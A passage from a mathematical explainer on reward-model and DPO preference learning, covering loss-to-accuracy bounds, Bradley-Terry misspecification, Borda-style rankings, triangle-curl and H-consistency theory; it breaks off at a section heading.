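$$\psi(\theta) = \tfrac12\big[(1+\theta)\ln(1+\theta) + (1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)\big] = \frac{\theta^2}{2} + \frac{\theta^4}{12} + \frac{\theta^6}{30} + \dots$$

The first term of the series is the cost that Pinsker's inequality gives, and all the other terms are positive.

| Annotators' split | Accuracy lost by siding with the minority (θ) | Exact minimum excess loss, ψ(θ) | Pinsker's value, θ²/2 | θ divided by ψ(θ) |
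|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 20.0 |
| 75–25 | 0.50 | 0.131 | 0.125 | 3.8 |
| 90–10 | 0.80 | 0.368 | 0.320 | 2.2 |
| Unanimous | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1.4 |

The function ψ is convex, so Jensen's inequality again extends the result from one pair to the average:

$$\psi(\text{accuracy shortfall}) \le \text{excess loss}.$$

In the running example, the upper bound on the shortfall drops from 0.274 to 0.273, which raises the guaranteed accuracy to 47.7%. The gain is small because ψ(θ) and θ²/2 differ noticeably only when the shortfall is large.

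Bartlett and colleagues prove a result of this form for surrogates in general and show that it cannot be improved without knowing more about the annotators. For any shortfall θ, there is a set of pairs and a model with exactly that shortfall and an excess loss arbitrarily close to ψ(θ). In one such case for the logistic loss, every pair splits about 64–36 and the model ranks every pair wrongly by a tiny margin. The excess loss is then about 0.038 and the shortfall about 0.27. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) gives the same curve and cites an earlier proof that it is tight. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) derives it again for classification with any number of classes. The square-root rate is therefore a property of the logistic loss that a better proof could not remove.

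### A better guarantee when few votes are close

The worst case occurs only if every pair splits about 64–36. The pairs in the running example split 75–25, so the worst case cannot occur there, and a bound that uses this fact should be stronger.

The last column of the table explains why. Siding with the minority on a 55–45 pair loses 20 units of accuracy per unit of excess loss, while on a 75–25 pair it loses only 3.8. A model that wants to lose as much accuracy as possible for a given loss should therefore make its mistakes on the closest votes. Bartlett and colleagues show that the ratio θ/ψ(θ) never rises as θ grows. If no pair is closer than some limit, so that |2η − 1| is at least θ₀ everywhere, then

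$$\text{accuracy shortfall} \le \frac{\theta_0}{\psi(\theta_0)} \times \text{excess loss}.$$

This bound is linear, so halving the excess loss halves the maximum shortfall. In the running example, θ₀ is 0.5, and 3.82 × 0.038 gives a shortfall of at most 0.144. The guaranteed accuracy rises to about 60.6%.

A model can get arbitrarily close to this figure. Suppose it gives exactly the right probability on 71% of pairs and gives the majority's response a probability just below 0.5 on the other 29%. Its loss is 0.60 and its accuracy is about 61%. Another model gives the majority's response a probability of 0.62 on every pair, which is too cautious, and a third gives it 0.855, which is too confident. Both also have a loss of 0.60, but they rank every pair correctly and reach 75% accuracy. A loss of 0.60 is therefore compatible with any accuracy between about 61% and 75%, even if we know exactly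 how the annotators vote.

If annotators are unanimous on every pair, θ₀ is 1 and the factor is 1/ln 2. The lowest possible loss is then zero and the best possible accuracy is 100%, so the excess loss equals the loss, the accuracy shortfall equals the error rate, and the result reduces to the ln 2 bound.

Real preference data will not satisfy a strict limit on close votes. Exact ties are harmless, because no ranking of them loses any accuracy, but a 51–49 pair violates the limit. Zhang applies the square-root argument to the close votes and the linear one to the rest. Bartlett and colleagues use a condition from earlier work by Mammen and Tsybakov, which requires the share of pairs with η within ε of ½, excluding exact ties, to be at most $c\,\varepsilon^{\beta}$ for some constants $c$ and β. A larger β means fewer close votes. Under this condition, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues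 implies that the shortfall for the logistic loss is at most a constant times the excess loss raised to the power $(1+\beta)/(2+\beta)$. This power is ½, as before, when β is zero and the condition excludes nothing, and it approaches 1 as β grows.

A middle case is when η is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Then β is 1 and the power is 2/3, so reducing the excess loss 100-fold reduces the permitted shortfall about 22-fold, compared with 10-fold under the square-root bound and 100-fold under the linear bound. The best possible accuracy is again 75%. With the same excess loss of 0.038, the worst possible model ranks the minority's choice higher on every pair whose majority is smaller than about 80%. Its shortfall is 0.18, between the 0.144 for pairs that all split 75–25 and the 0.273 when nothing is known about the annotators.

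### Other losses offer the same kind of guarantee

These results do not require the surrogate to be a KL divergence. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, on every pair with a majority preference, predicting the minority preference always gives a loss strictly above the minimum. They prove that this property is necessary and sufficient for consistency, meaning that any sequence of models whose loss approaches the lowest possible value also approaches the highest possible accuracy. Without the property, this fails for some annotators.

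For a convex loss, the test is whether it has a negative derivative at Δ = 0. The logistic loss passes, with a slope of −½ there. Bartlett and colleagues give an example that fails, a loss equal to $e^{-2\Delta}$ when Δ is negative or zero and $e^{-\Delta}$ when Δ is positive. This loss is convex and always falls as Δ grows, but it has a kink at zero and so no derivative there. On a 60–40 split, the expected loss is lowest at Δ = 0, so a perfectly trained model would score the two responses equally even though a clear majority prefers one of them.

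The hinge loss, max(1 − Δ, 0), which support vector machines use, has a better guarantee for accuracy than the logistic loss. Its exact curve is θ, so the accuracy shortfall never exceeds the excess hinge loss, with no square root and no condition on close votes. The two excess losses aren't directly comparable, since 0.04 of excess hinge loss may be harder to achieve than 0.04 of excess logistic loss. Still, Zhang wrote in 2004 that there was no practical evidence that logistic regression classified better than support vector machines.

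The hinge loss discards information about the size of the majority. Its ideal Δ is 1 whenever most annotators prefer the first response and −1 whenever most prefer the second, so a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split in favor of the same response give the same Δ. The logistic loss recovers η itself, and reinforcement learning depends on that scale. Many convex losses would eventually get the rankings right, so the stronger reason to use the KL-based loss is that it also recovers the probabilities.

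Bartlett and colleagues add a computational argument that applies to all these surrogates. Training cannot minimise the shortfall itself, but it can often find a model with nearly the lowest surrogate loss, and such a model also has nearly the lowest available upper bound on its shortfall.

### The lowest possible loss is usually unknown

Using any of these inequalities except the ln 2 bound requires knowing the lowest possible loss, which can't be determined from one vote per pair. Converting a shortfall into an accuracy also requires knowing the best possible accuracy, which is unknown for the same reason.

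Underestimating the lowest possible loss keeps the bound valid but makes it looser, because the excess looks larger than it is. In the running example, assuming that a loss of zero is possible gives a square-root bound of 1.10 on the shortfall, which rules out nothing. Overestimating the lowest possible loss can make the bound too small. This can happen when the estimate is the lowest loss that any trained model has reached so far, since the true minimum may be well below that. Suppose the best competitor in the example has a loss of 0.58. The excess then appears to be 0.02, which gives a bound of 0.20, although models with a loss of 0.60 can have a shortfall of up to 0.27 when nothing is known about the split.

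Collecting a few votes per pair is of limited help because the observed votes tend to understate the entropy. With three votes on a pair that truly splits 75–25, all three agree 44% of the time, and the observed entropy is zero. Otherwise they split 2–1, which gives an entropy of 0.637. The average over many such pairs is 0.358, far below the true 0.562. The excess loss would then appear to be 0.242 instead of 0.038, which would raise the permitted shortfall from 0.27 to 0.70. The guarantee would still hold, but it would be much weaker.

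The agreement rate between annotators narrows the range of possible accuracies but does not fully determine it. The reward model discussed earlier has a loss of 0.50 on fresh votes from annotators who agree 72% of the time. The table shows three patterns of disagreement that produce this agreement rate. Its last column gives the lowest accuracy a model could have with a loss of 0.50 under each pattern.

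| Pattern of disagreement | Lowest possible loss | Best possible accuracy | Lowest accuracy at a loss of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair splits about 83–17 | 0.45 | 83% | 70% |
| Unanimous on 44% of pairs, evenly split on the rest | 0.39 | 72% | 56% |
| Unanimous on 28% of pairs, split about 74–26 on the rest | 0.42 | 81% | 47% |

In the bottom row, the worst model ranks all the unanimous pairs correctly and with certainty, which adds nothing to its loss. It then ranks every other pair wrongly by a tiny margin, for a loss of ln 2 each. Such a model is contrived, because a network that learned the unanimous pairs perfectly would normally learn something about the 74–26 pairs as well. But the example shows that a reasonably low loss and a known agreement rate do not by themselves exclude an accuracy below 50%. Showing that a reward model does better than this requires measuring its accuracy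 or knowing more about how it makes mistakes.

When two models are evaluated on the same pairs, the unknown minimum loss is the same for both, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excess losses. One can therefore tell which model is closer to the annotators' probabilities without knowing η, but the closer model is not necessarily more accurate.

### High accuracy does not imply a low loss

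Accuracy ignores the size of Δ, so high accuracy puts no upper bound on the loss. Suppose annotators are unanimous on every pair and a model ranks every pair correctly with a Δ of 0.001. Its accuracy is 100%, but its loss is 0.6926, almost the same as that of a model that scores all responses equally. The loss can also be much higher. If annotators split 75–25 on every pair and a model always scores the majority's choice higher with a Δ of 20, its accuracy is 75%, the best possible. Its loss is 5.0, because it assigns almost no probability to the actual outcome of a quarter of the votes. At a Δ of 100 the loss would be 25, and it keeps growing without limit as Δ increases.

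A single badly misranked vote can have the same effect. A model might rank 9,999 of 10,000 recorded votes correctly and miss the last one with a Δ of −10,000. Its accuracy is 99.99%, but that one vote alone brings its average loss to 1.0, which is higher than the loss of a model that has learned nothing.

The two measures can also disagree about less extreme models. For example, on ten pairs where annotators are unanimous, a cautious model might rank nine correctly, each with a Δ of 0.1, and one wrongly, with a Δ of −0.1. A bold model might rank eight correctly, each with a Δ of 3, and two wrongly, each with a Δ of −0.5.

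| | Accuracy | Logistic loss | Largest error rate the ln 2 bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 90% | 0.654 | 94% |
| Bold model | 80% | 0.234 | 34% |

The cautious model is more accurate, even though the bold model has barely a third of its loss and a much stronger guarantee. Both satisfy the bound, which limits how inaccurate a model can be but doesn't determine which of two models within that limit is more accurate.

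The bold model still has the lower loss after both models' scores are rescaled. Multiplying all the cautious model's scores by 22 reduces its loss to 0.325, the lowest that any rescaling can achieve, but the bold model, rescaled in the same way, reaches 0.229. The bold model is much less confident in its mistakes than in its correct rankings, so its scores show which rankings to trust. The cautious model is equally confident about all ten pairs, including the one it gets wrong. This difference lowers the bold model's loss but does not affect accuracy. The cautious model is still the better choice for someone who only needs to identify the better response in each pair.

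For almost any two losses, however far apart, the model with the higher loss may be the more accurate one. If annotators disagree on some pairs, a model that ranks every pair correctly, and so has the best possible accuracy, can have any excess loss above zero, depending on how far its probabilities are from the annotators'. Only a model with zero excess loss is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as every other.

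## What changes when each response must have a single score

The guarantees so far allowed a model to choose the score difference Δ separately for each pair. A reward model cannot do this. It gives each response one score, so the differences around any three responses cancel:

$$\Delta(a,b)+\Delta(b,c)+\Delta(c,a) = (r_a-r_b)+(r_b-r_c)+(r_c-r_a) = 0.$$

The same is true of DPO, where the score comes from the ratio of the policy to the reference model. The ideal Δ for a pair is the log-odds of the annotators' preference, and real log-odds need not cancel in this way. When they don't, no reward model can reach the lowest possible loss, however large it is. The reward model that comes closest may also rank some pairs wrongly.

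### A consistent order that no scores can reproduce

Suppose annotators compare three responses, a, b and c, to the same prompt, and see each pair equally often. They prefer a to b 60% of the time, b to c 99% of the time, and a to c 60% of the time. The majority preferences are consistent with ranking a first, b second and c third.

Each annotator can also be consistent. The three percentages arise if 60% of annotators rank the responses a, b, c, 39% rank them b, c, a, and 1% rank them c, b, a. Response a is then divisive, since everyone ranks it either first or last, and almost everyone ranks c below b.

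The log-odds are 0.41 for a over b and 4.60 for b over c. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a over c would be their sum, 5.00, and annotators would prefer a to c 99.3% of the time. But they prefer a only 60% of the time, so no list of scores reproduces all three probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model requires both a consistent order and strengths of preference that add up along a chain of comparisons.

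Sometimes no ranking of the responses can match the majority preference on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of annotators prefer the first response to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. A model that could treat each pair separately would reach 66.7% accuracy. Any ranking must contradict the majority on at least one pair, so the best ranking reaches 55.6%. By symmetry, the scores that minimise the loss are all equal, so their accuracy is 50%.

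### The closest Bradley-Terry model

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that in such cases, minimising the logistic loss picks the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence from the annotators' probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. This result follows from splitting the loss into entropy and divergence.

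For the responses a, b and c, the closest model is easy to calculate. At the minimum, a small change to any one score must leave the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $r_y$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{z \ne y} \sigma(r_y - r_z) = \sum_{z \ne y} P(y \text{ beats } z).$$

The model must therefore predict the correct total win rate for each response, even if it gets the individual pairs wrong. The totals are 1.20 for a, 1.39 for b and 0.41 for c. The scores that reproduce them are 1.22 for a, 1.51 for b and 0 for c, up to an added constant.

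| Preference | Annotators | Closest Bradley-Terry model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 43% | 0.059 |
| b over c | 99% | 82% | 0.159 |
| a over c | 60% | 77% | 0.073 |

This model ranks b first, with a predicted probability of 0.57 that b beats a. Its accuracy is 66.3%, while the ranking a, b, c would give 73%. The excess loss is the average of the last column, 0.097. The actual accuracy shortfall is 0.067, well below the Pinsker bound of 0.44 for that excess loss.

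But among models that give each response a single score, the one with the lowest loss is not the most accurate. Scores that put a even slightly ahead of b have a loss of at least 0.569 nats, compared with 0.565 for the lowest-loss model. Minimizing the loss therefore reduces it by 0.005 nats but lowers accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. The near-unanimous preference for b over c puts b's score far above c's, while the modest preference for a over c keeps a's score closer to c's. Raising a's score above b's would make the model overestimate the probability that a is preferred to c. Collecting more votes would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities.

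Pukdee and colleagues also show that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly if, for each prompt, winning responses come from one distribution and losing responses come independently from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability as a winner and its probability as a loser. Engineers can meet this condition by generating good and bad responses separately. Pairs made by editing a bad response into a good one are not independent, so the Bradley-Terry model may not fit them.

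To test the theory, Pukdee and colleagues built an artificial problem with known probabilities. Sixteen items served as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network gave each prompt-response pair a true score between −1 and 1. The researchers simulated two groups of annotators. The first followed the Bradley-Terry model with these scores. For the second, they altered the probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. They trained reward models on samples from each group.

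| Comparisons | Error in scores, Bradley-Terry annotators | Error in scores, altered annotators | Error in probabilities, Bradley-Terry annotators | Error in probabilities, altered annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

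The score errors are root-mean-square distances from the target scores, and the probability errors are average absolute differences in percentage points. In both groups, the learned scores approached the same target. The predicted probabilities remained much less accurate for the altered annotators, as the theory implies. But their error was still falling at the largest sample, so the experiment doesn't show where it would level off. It also doesn't show how often the closest Bradley-Terry model ranks pairs wrongly, because the researchers chose the alteration to preserve the target scores.

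### Borda counting and disagreement between people

The order b, a, c comes from Borda counting, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat a randomly chosen opponent. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the logistic loss leads to the same ranking when each response has its own free score and the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from one distribution. The fitted model predicts each response's average win rate correctly, and that predicted rate rises with the response's score because a higher score improves its chances against every opponent. Sorting by score is therefore the same as sorting by win rate. In the example, b wins 69.5% of its comparisons and a wins 60%.

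The ranking of a and b therefore depends on c and on how often annotators compare each pair, even if their preferences between a and b stay the same. The model would rank a above b if c were not in the dataset, or if annotators compared a and b about twice as often as each of the other pairs.

Whether the closest model's scoring of b above a is a mistake depends on the purpose. It is a mistake by preference accuracy, because most annotators prefer a to b. But 40% of them rank a last, and nobody ranks b last. Borda counting favours widely acceptable responses over those with strong but narrow support, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Critics object that this rewards blandness.

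Training on majority labels can restore the majority order. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems do this, and that the resulting rule ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote. This works only if the labels match the true majority often enough. With three votes per pair, the majority label favours a over b only 65% of the time, and the model still ranks b first. With five votes, it does so 68% of the time, just enough for the model to rank a first. Majority labels also discard the size of each majority, which made the scores useful for reinforcement learning.

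This mismatch can arise naturally because people have different tastes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang assume that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities between 0 and 1. A constant $k$ determines how reliably people choose the response with the higher utility. The average of several people's Bradley-Terry probabilities generally does not have the Bradley-Terry form, so a single reward model cannot represent the group.

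One of their cases again uses three responses. A large majority assigns utilities of $1/k$ to a, 0 to b and 1 to c, while a tiny minority assigns 1 to b and 0 to the others. The majority chooses a over b about 73% of the time. But c appears in the data far more often than the other two, so a and b are nearly always compared with c. The minority's votes for b against c slightly outnumber the extra votes that a receives from the majority, so the reward model scores b above a. Gölz and colleagues describe this as sacrificing accuracy on the rare pair to fit the common ones.

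The error would barely lower accuracy on the recorded comparisons, since few of them involve both a and b, but it can still make the policy much worse. If the reference model almost never writes c, a limit on the KL divergence keeps the policy from writing it either, so the choice is between a and b, and training pushes the policy towards b. The best achievable average utility can then exceed the policy's by a factor that grows exponentially with $k$. The construction requires the responses that annotators compare to differ greatly from those that the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether such a large gap in utility can occur when the two match.

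### Measuring the mismatch with triangle-curl

The failure in the first example comes from log-odds that don't cancel around a triangle, and Wills and colleagues use the size of that remainder to measure the problem. Write $f(y_1,y_2)$ for the log-odds that annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. The curl of three responses is

$$f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1),$$

and the triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}$, is the average of its square over prompts and over triples of independently drawn responses. Wills and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Squaring prevents positive and negative curls from cancelling in the average.

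Their main result bounds the excess loss of the best model in a class $S$ of score functions:

$$\inf_{s\in S}\,(\text{excess loss}) \le \frac18 \inf_{s\in S}\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big] + \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}.$$

Here $s^*$ gives each response a score equal to its average log-odds against a random opponent. The first term measures how far the class is from reproducing $s^*$, and it shrinks as models become more flexible. The second term depends only on the annotators.

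The coefficient 1/24 is the product of 1/8 and 1/3. The 1/8 comes from the second derivative of the expected loss on a pair, $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which is at most 1/4, so a $\Delta$ that differs from the ideal by $\varepsilon$ adds at most $\varepsilon^2/8$ to the loss. The 1/3 comes from the average squared error of $s^*$, which is exactly $\mathcal{I}/3$ because $s^*$ gives the best least-squares approximation to the log-odds by score differences.

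A lower bound holds under stricter conditions. Every true preference probability, and every probability that a model in the class can predict, must lie strictly between some δ and 1 − δ. The second derivative is then at least $\delta^2$, and the same argument shows that the excess loss is at least

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal{I}.$$

Under these conditions, a nonzero triangle-curl puts a lower bound on the loss of every model in the class. A class with unlimited scores does not meet these conditions, so Wills and colleagues also analyse networks whose scores they clip to the range from −B to B. When the preference on a pair is unanimous, the log-odds are infinite and neither bound applies.

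Triangle-curl identifies the cause of the excess loss precisely but predicts its size only roughly. For a, b and c, the curl is 4.60. Averaged over the three pairs, the upper bound on the excess loss is 0.29, about three times the actual 0.097. That upper bound allows an accuracy shortfall of up to 0.77, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The lower bound is about 0.0001, because the 99% preference requires δ to be below 0.01. The proof replaces δ(1 − δ) with the smaller δ². Keeping δ(1 − δ) would raise the lower bound to about 0.012.

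### Which errors more data or a larger model can remove

Wills and colleagues then add the effect of learning from a finite dataset. For a clipped ReLU network, a standard type of neural network, that minimises the loss on $n$ comparisons, they prove that with probability at least 1 − α

$$\text{excess loss} \le C\left(\frac{1}{L^2N^2}\right)^{2\gamma/d} + \frac{\mathcal{I}}{24} + 8\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

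$L$ and $N$ set the network's depth and width, $d$ is the number of inputs, $C$ is a constant, and γ, which is at most 1, describes how smoothly the target scores vary. $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well networks of this size can fit random noise in $n$ examples, and $M = \ln(1+e^{2B})$ is the largest loss a clipped model can have on one comparison. The accuracy shortfall is at most the square root of twice the right-hand side.

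| Source of excess loss | More comparisons | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| The network cannot reproduce the best scores | No effect | Shrinks |
| The sample differs from the population | Shrinks | Can grow |
| Preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model | No effect | No effect |

If training stops before reaching the minimum, the remaining optimisation error is added to the bound.

The bound's separation into terms is more informative than its numerical values. If scores are clipped to between −2 and 2, α is 0.05 and there are 100,000 comparisons, the last term alone is 0.035, which allows a shortfall of 26 percentage points. The first term shrinks extremely slowly when there are many inputs. Even with only 128 inputs and γ at 1, halving that term requires multiplying $L \times N$ by about four billion. Real networks may do far better than these worst-case rates.

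How much additional comparisons help also depends on which pairs they cover. Pukdee and colleagues define a quantity called connectivity, which is high when any two score functions that differ on the test responses also differ noticeably on the training pairs. They trained linear scorers on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The scorer trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2% accuracy. The one trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity to the test pairs, reached 78.4%, and those trained on two safety-focused datasets with much lower connectivity reached 74.0% and 74.8%. These results fit the theory, but four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of other differences, such as subject matter.

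### When the model cannot express the right scores

A policy with a limited number of parameters can fail to fit annotators' preferences even when the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) analyse this problem for DPO in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Such a policy can express only some combinations of scores, and DPO finds the combination closest in KL divergence to the annotators' preferences, again weighting each pair by its frequency.

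In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model writes each equally often. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The third response's probability always lies between the other two, so this policy cannot make both of the better responses more likely than the worst.

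If nearly all the data compare the first response with the third, DPO raises θ to match the annotators' 73% preference for the first. This makes the second response, which is the best, less likely. With the KL penalty β at 1, the trained policy writes the first response 67% of the time, the second 9% and the third 24%. The average reward falls from the untrained reference model's 2 to 1.85. DPO raises θ, and so lowers the average reward, whenever the first and third responses are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs.

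Relative accuracy on the training distribution would look excellent, because the model ranks the dominant pair correctly. Unlimited data and perfect optimisation would not fix the problem, but a more flexible policy would, so this is a case of the first row in the table above. RLHF with a separate, accurate reward model would also avoid the problem here. It would lower θ, because it maximises the average reward directly instead of trying to match every recorded preference.

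Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified form of DPO that adds an adjustable offset to the score of each training response. A penalty steers the offsets towards changes that would leave the ideal RLHF policy the same. The offsets can then absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained with AuxDPO on UltraFeedback correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The model scored 27.1% with ordinary DPO and 25.4% before either kind of training. These gains are large, but they do not prove that limited expressiveness caused DPO's lower score, since the offsets might also absorb mistaken votes.

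Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a fitted linear scorer can rank y′ above y even when every annotator prefers y. Under the logistic loss, a scorer that can set each response's score independently never does this if every pair is equally common. In a linear scorer, the same few weights determine all the score differences, so fitting many other comparisons can reverse the ranking of one pair.

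Dong and colleagues examine the effect of richer features. A reward model computes each score from a response's features, so two responses with identical features must receive the same score. They split the excess loss exactly into two parts. The embedding loss is the KL divergence caused by merging responses that annotators distinguish. The agreement cost is the divergence between the preferences that remain after merging and the best probabilities that scores can produce. It also includes any further error if the scores are not the best ones.

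Suppose the features cannot distinguish b from c. The model can then learn only that a wins 60% of the time, which one score difference reproduces exactly, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is 0.212. Richer features that separate b from c reduce the embedding loss to zero but raise the agreement cost to 0.097. The model now ranks b above a, but overall accuracy still rises from 56.7% to 66.3% because it can also rank b above c.

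Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can be harmful. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. However, if the richer features include all the information in the simpler ones, any scores available with the simpler features are still available. The lowest achievable total therefore cannot rise, and in the example it fell from 0.212 to 0.097. An intermediate minimum must have another source, such as imperfect fitting, limited data or richer features that omit some of the information in the simpler ones. The paper's lower bound also covers only models whose score differences stay within certain limits, and those limits change with the features. The decomposition is sound, but it does not by itself justify using a weaker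 representation.

### Comparing pairs directly

One remedy is to replace the single score with a pairwise model, which takes both responses as input and outputs Δ for that pair. The only requirement is that swapping the responses reverses the sign of Δ. The differences need not sum to zero around a cycle of three responses, so a flexible enough model can reach the lowest possible loss and the highest possible accuracy. Its accuracy would be 73% on a, b and c, and 66.7% on the two-thirds cycle.

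Preferences are harder to use without a single score for each response. Picking the best of 16 responses takes 16 evaluations with a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 120. If the preferences form a cycle, there is no best response to pick. Reinforcement learning also needs a new objective, because it normally maximises a score.

Nash learning from human feedback provides such an objective. It sets up a game between two policies, in which each does better the more often annotators prefer its responses to the other's. The goal is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. Without a KL penalty, the solution for a, b and c is always to write a, since a beats both alternatives, and the solution for the cycle is to write each response a third of the time. In practice, training approaches the solution by having the policy compete against versions of itself,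 which is more complicated than maximising a fixed score.

Gölz and colleagues show that this can help when people disagree. When $k$ is 5, someone choosing between responses worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Nash learning then achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility, whatever the reference model and the KL limit. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a larger share for every number of responses. RLHF is proven to achieve at least 16% without a KL limit, but it can achieve much less with one. These are worst-case figures, and the gap between the two methods may be much smaller on ordinary data.

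An unrestricted pairwise model also has more to estimate than a scorer does. For 100 responses to one prompt, it must estimate 4,950 preferences, one for each pair, while the scorer must estimate 99 differences. The scorer assumes that strengths of preference add up, so each vote informs many comparisons. When votes are scarce, this benefit can outweigh the error if the assumption is mildly wrong.

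The choice therefore depends on how badly the Bradley-Terry model fails on the data at hand, which is hard to measure. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl to future work. The estimate would require preference probabilities for all three pairs in many triples, and a dataset with one pair per prompt contains no triples. A practical alternative is to train both kinds of model and compare their logistic losses on the same fresh pairs. If the pairwise model's loss were clearly lower, its probabilities would be closer to the annotators', but its accuracy would still need a separate check.

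## What changes when the model class is a neural network

The guarantees so far compare a model's loss with the lowest loss any function could reach, which a neural network of a given size may never approach. A guarantee relative to the best network of the same kind would help, because training looks for that network. Mohri and Zhong argue in *Mind the Gap* that no such guarantee exists for preference learning unless models keep a minimum distance between scores. Their theorem is correct, but it covers fewer networks than they suggest, and it does not imply that a model with a loss near zero can rank many pairs wrongly.

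### Measuring from the best model in the class

The excess loss has two parts:

$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{(\text{loss} - \text{lowest loss in the class})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(\text{lowest loss in the class} - \text{lowest possible loss})}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) point out in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* that guarantees for unrestricted models can mislead when the model class is restricted. They cite Long and Servedio's result that, in some restricted classes, minimising a consistent loss leaves a constant error, while minimising an inconsistent one brings the error close to zero.

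The responses a, b and c from the previous section are a small example of the problem. The scores with the lowest loss have zero estimation error, yet their accuracy is 6.7 percentage points below that of the best ranking. A bound based on estimation error alone would incorrectly imply no shortfall.

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, introduced guarantees for a particular class, which they denote H. In the form that Mao and colleagues use, these read

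$$\text{shortfall within the class} + M_{\text{acc}} \le \Gamma\big(\text{estimation error} + M_{\text{loss}}\big),$$

where the shortfall is now measured from the most accurate model in the class, and Γ is an increasing function. $M_{\text{loss}}$ is a correction called the minimizability gap. To compute it, find the lowest loss that some model in the class can reach on each pair separately, average these values over pairs, and subtract the result from the lowest average loss that a single model can reach. $M_{\text{acc}}$ is the same quantity for the error rate. For a, b and c, $M_{\text{loss}}$ is 0.097, because scores can fit any one pair perfectly but not all three together. If the class contains every function, both gaps vanish and the formula becomes an ordinary bound on the excess loss.

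Useful functions Γ exist for yes-or-no classification. For ranking, however, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) found in *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates* that no meaningful bound of this form exists for most classes used in practice, including linear scorers and neural networks. A classifier can be confident about any example because it can add a constant to its output. That constant cancels in a score difference, so if the network receives almost identical inputs for two responses, their scores may be almost equal whatever the weights are.

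### The proof: one pair with nearly equal scores

Mohri and Zhong's theorem makes three assumptions about the model class. First, for any ε > 0, there is a pair of responses whose scores differ by at most ε under every model in the class. They call this equicontinuity, although their version is weaker than the standard one. Second, for every pair, one model in the class scores the first response higher and another scores the second higher. Third, the class contains the zero function, which scores every response 0.

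Take ε to be 0.01 and choose a pair that no model separates by more than that. Let all the data consist of this one pair, and let every annotator prefer the second response. With only one pair, both minimizability gaps are zero. The rest of the proof compares three models:

| | Logistic loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of any kind | 0 | 100% |
| Best model in the class | at least 0.6882 | 100% |
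| Zero function | 0.6931 | 0% |

The best model in the class ranks the pair correctly, but its score difference is at most 0.01, so its loss is at least $\ln(1+e^{-0.01})$, or 0.6882. The zero function has a loss of $\ln 2$, which is at most 0.005 higher than the best model's. It scores the two responses equally, and Mohri and Zhong count a tie as ranking the first response higher, so the zero function ranks this pair incorrectly.

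Any valid Γ must therefore allow a shortfall of 100% at an estimation error of 0.005. If Γ is continuous at zero, repeating the argument with smaller and smaller ε shows that Γ must also allow a 100% shortfall when the estimation error is zero. Γ then guarantees only that accuracy falls short by at most 100%.

This is consistent with the square-root bound, which measures the excess from the first row of the table. The zero function's excess is 0.6931, and $\sqrt{2 \times 0.6931}$ is 1.18, so that bound also permits a shortfall of 100%. The class-relative bound measures the excess from the second row, which leaves out the approximation error, and that error accounts for almost all of the zero function's excess.

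### How far the theorem reaches

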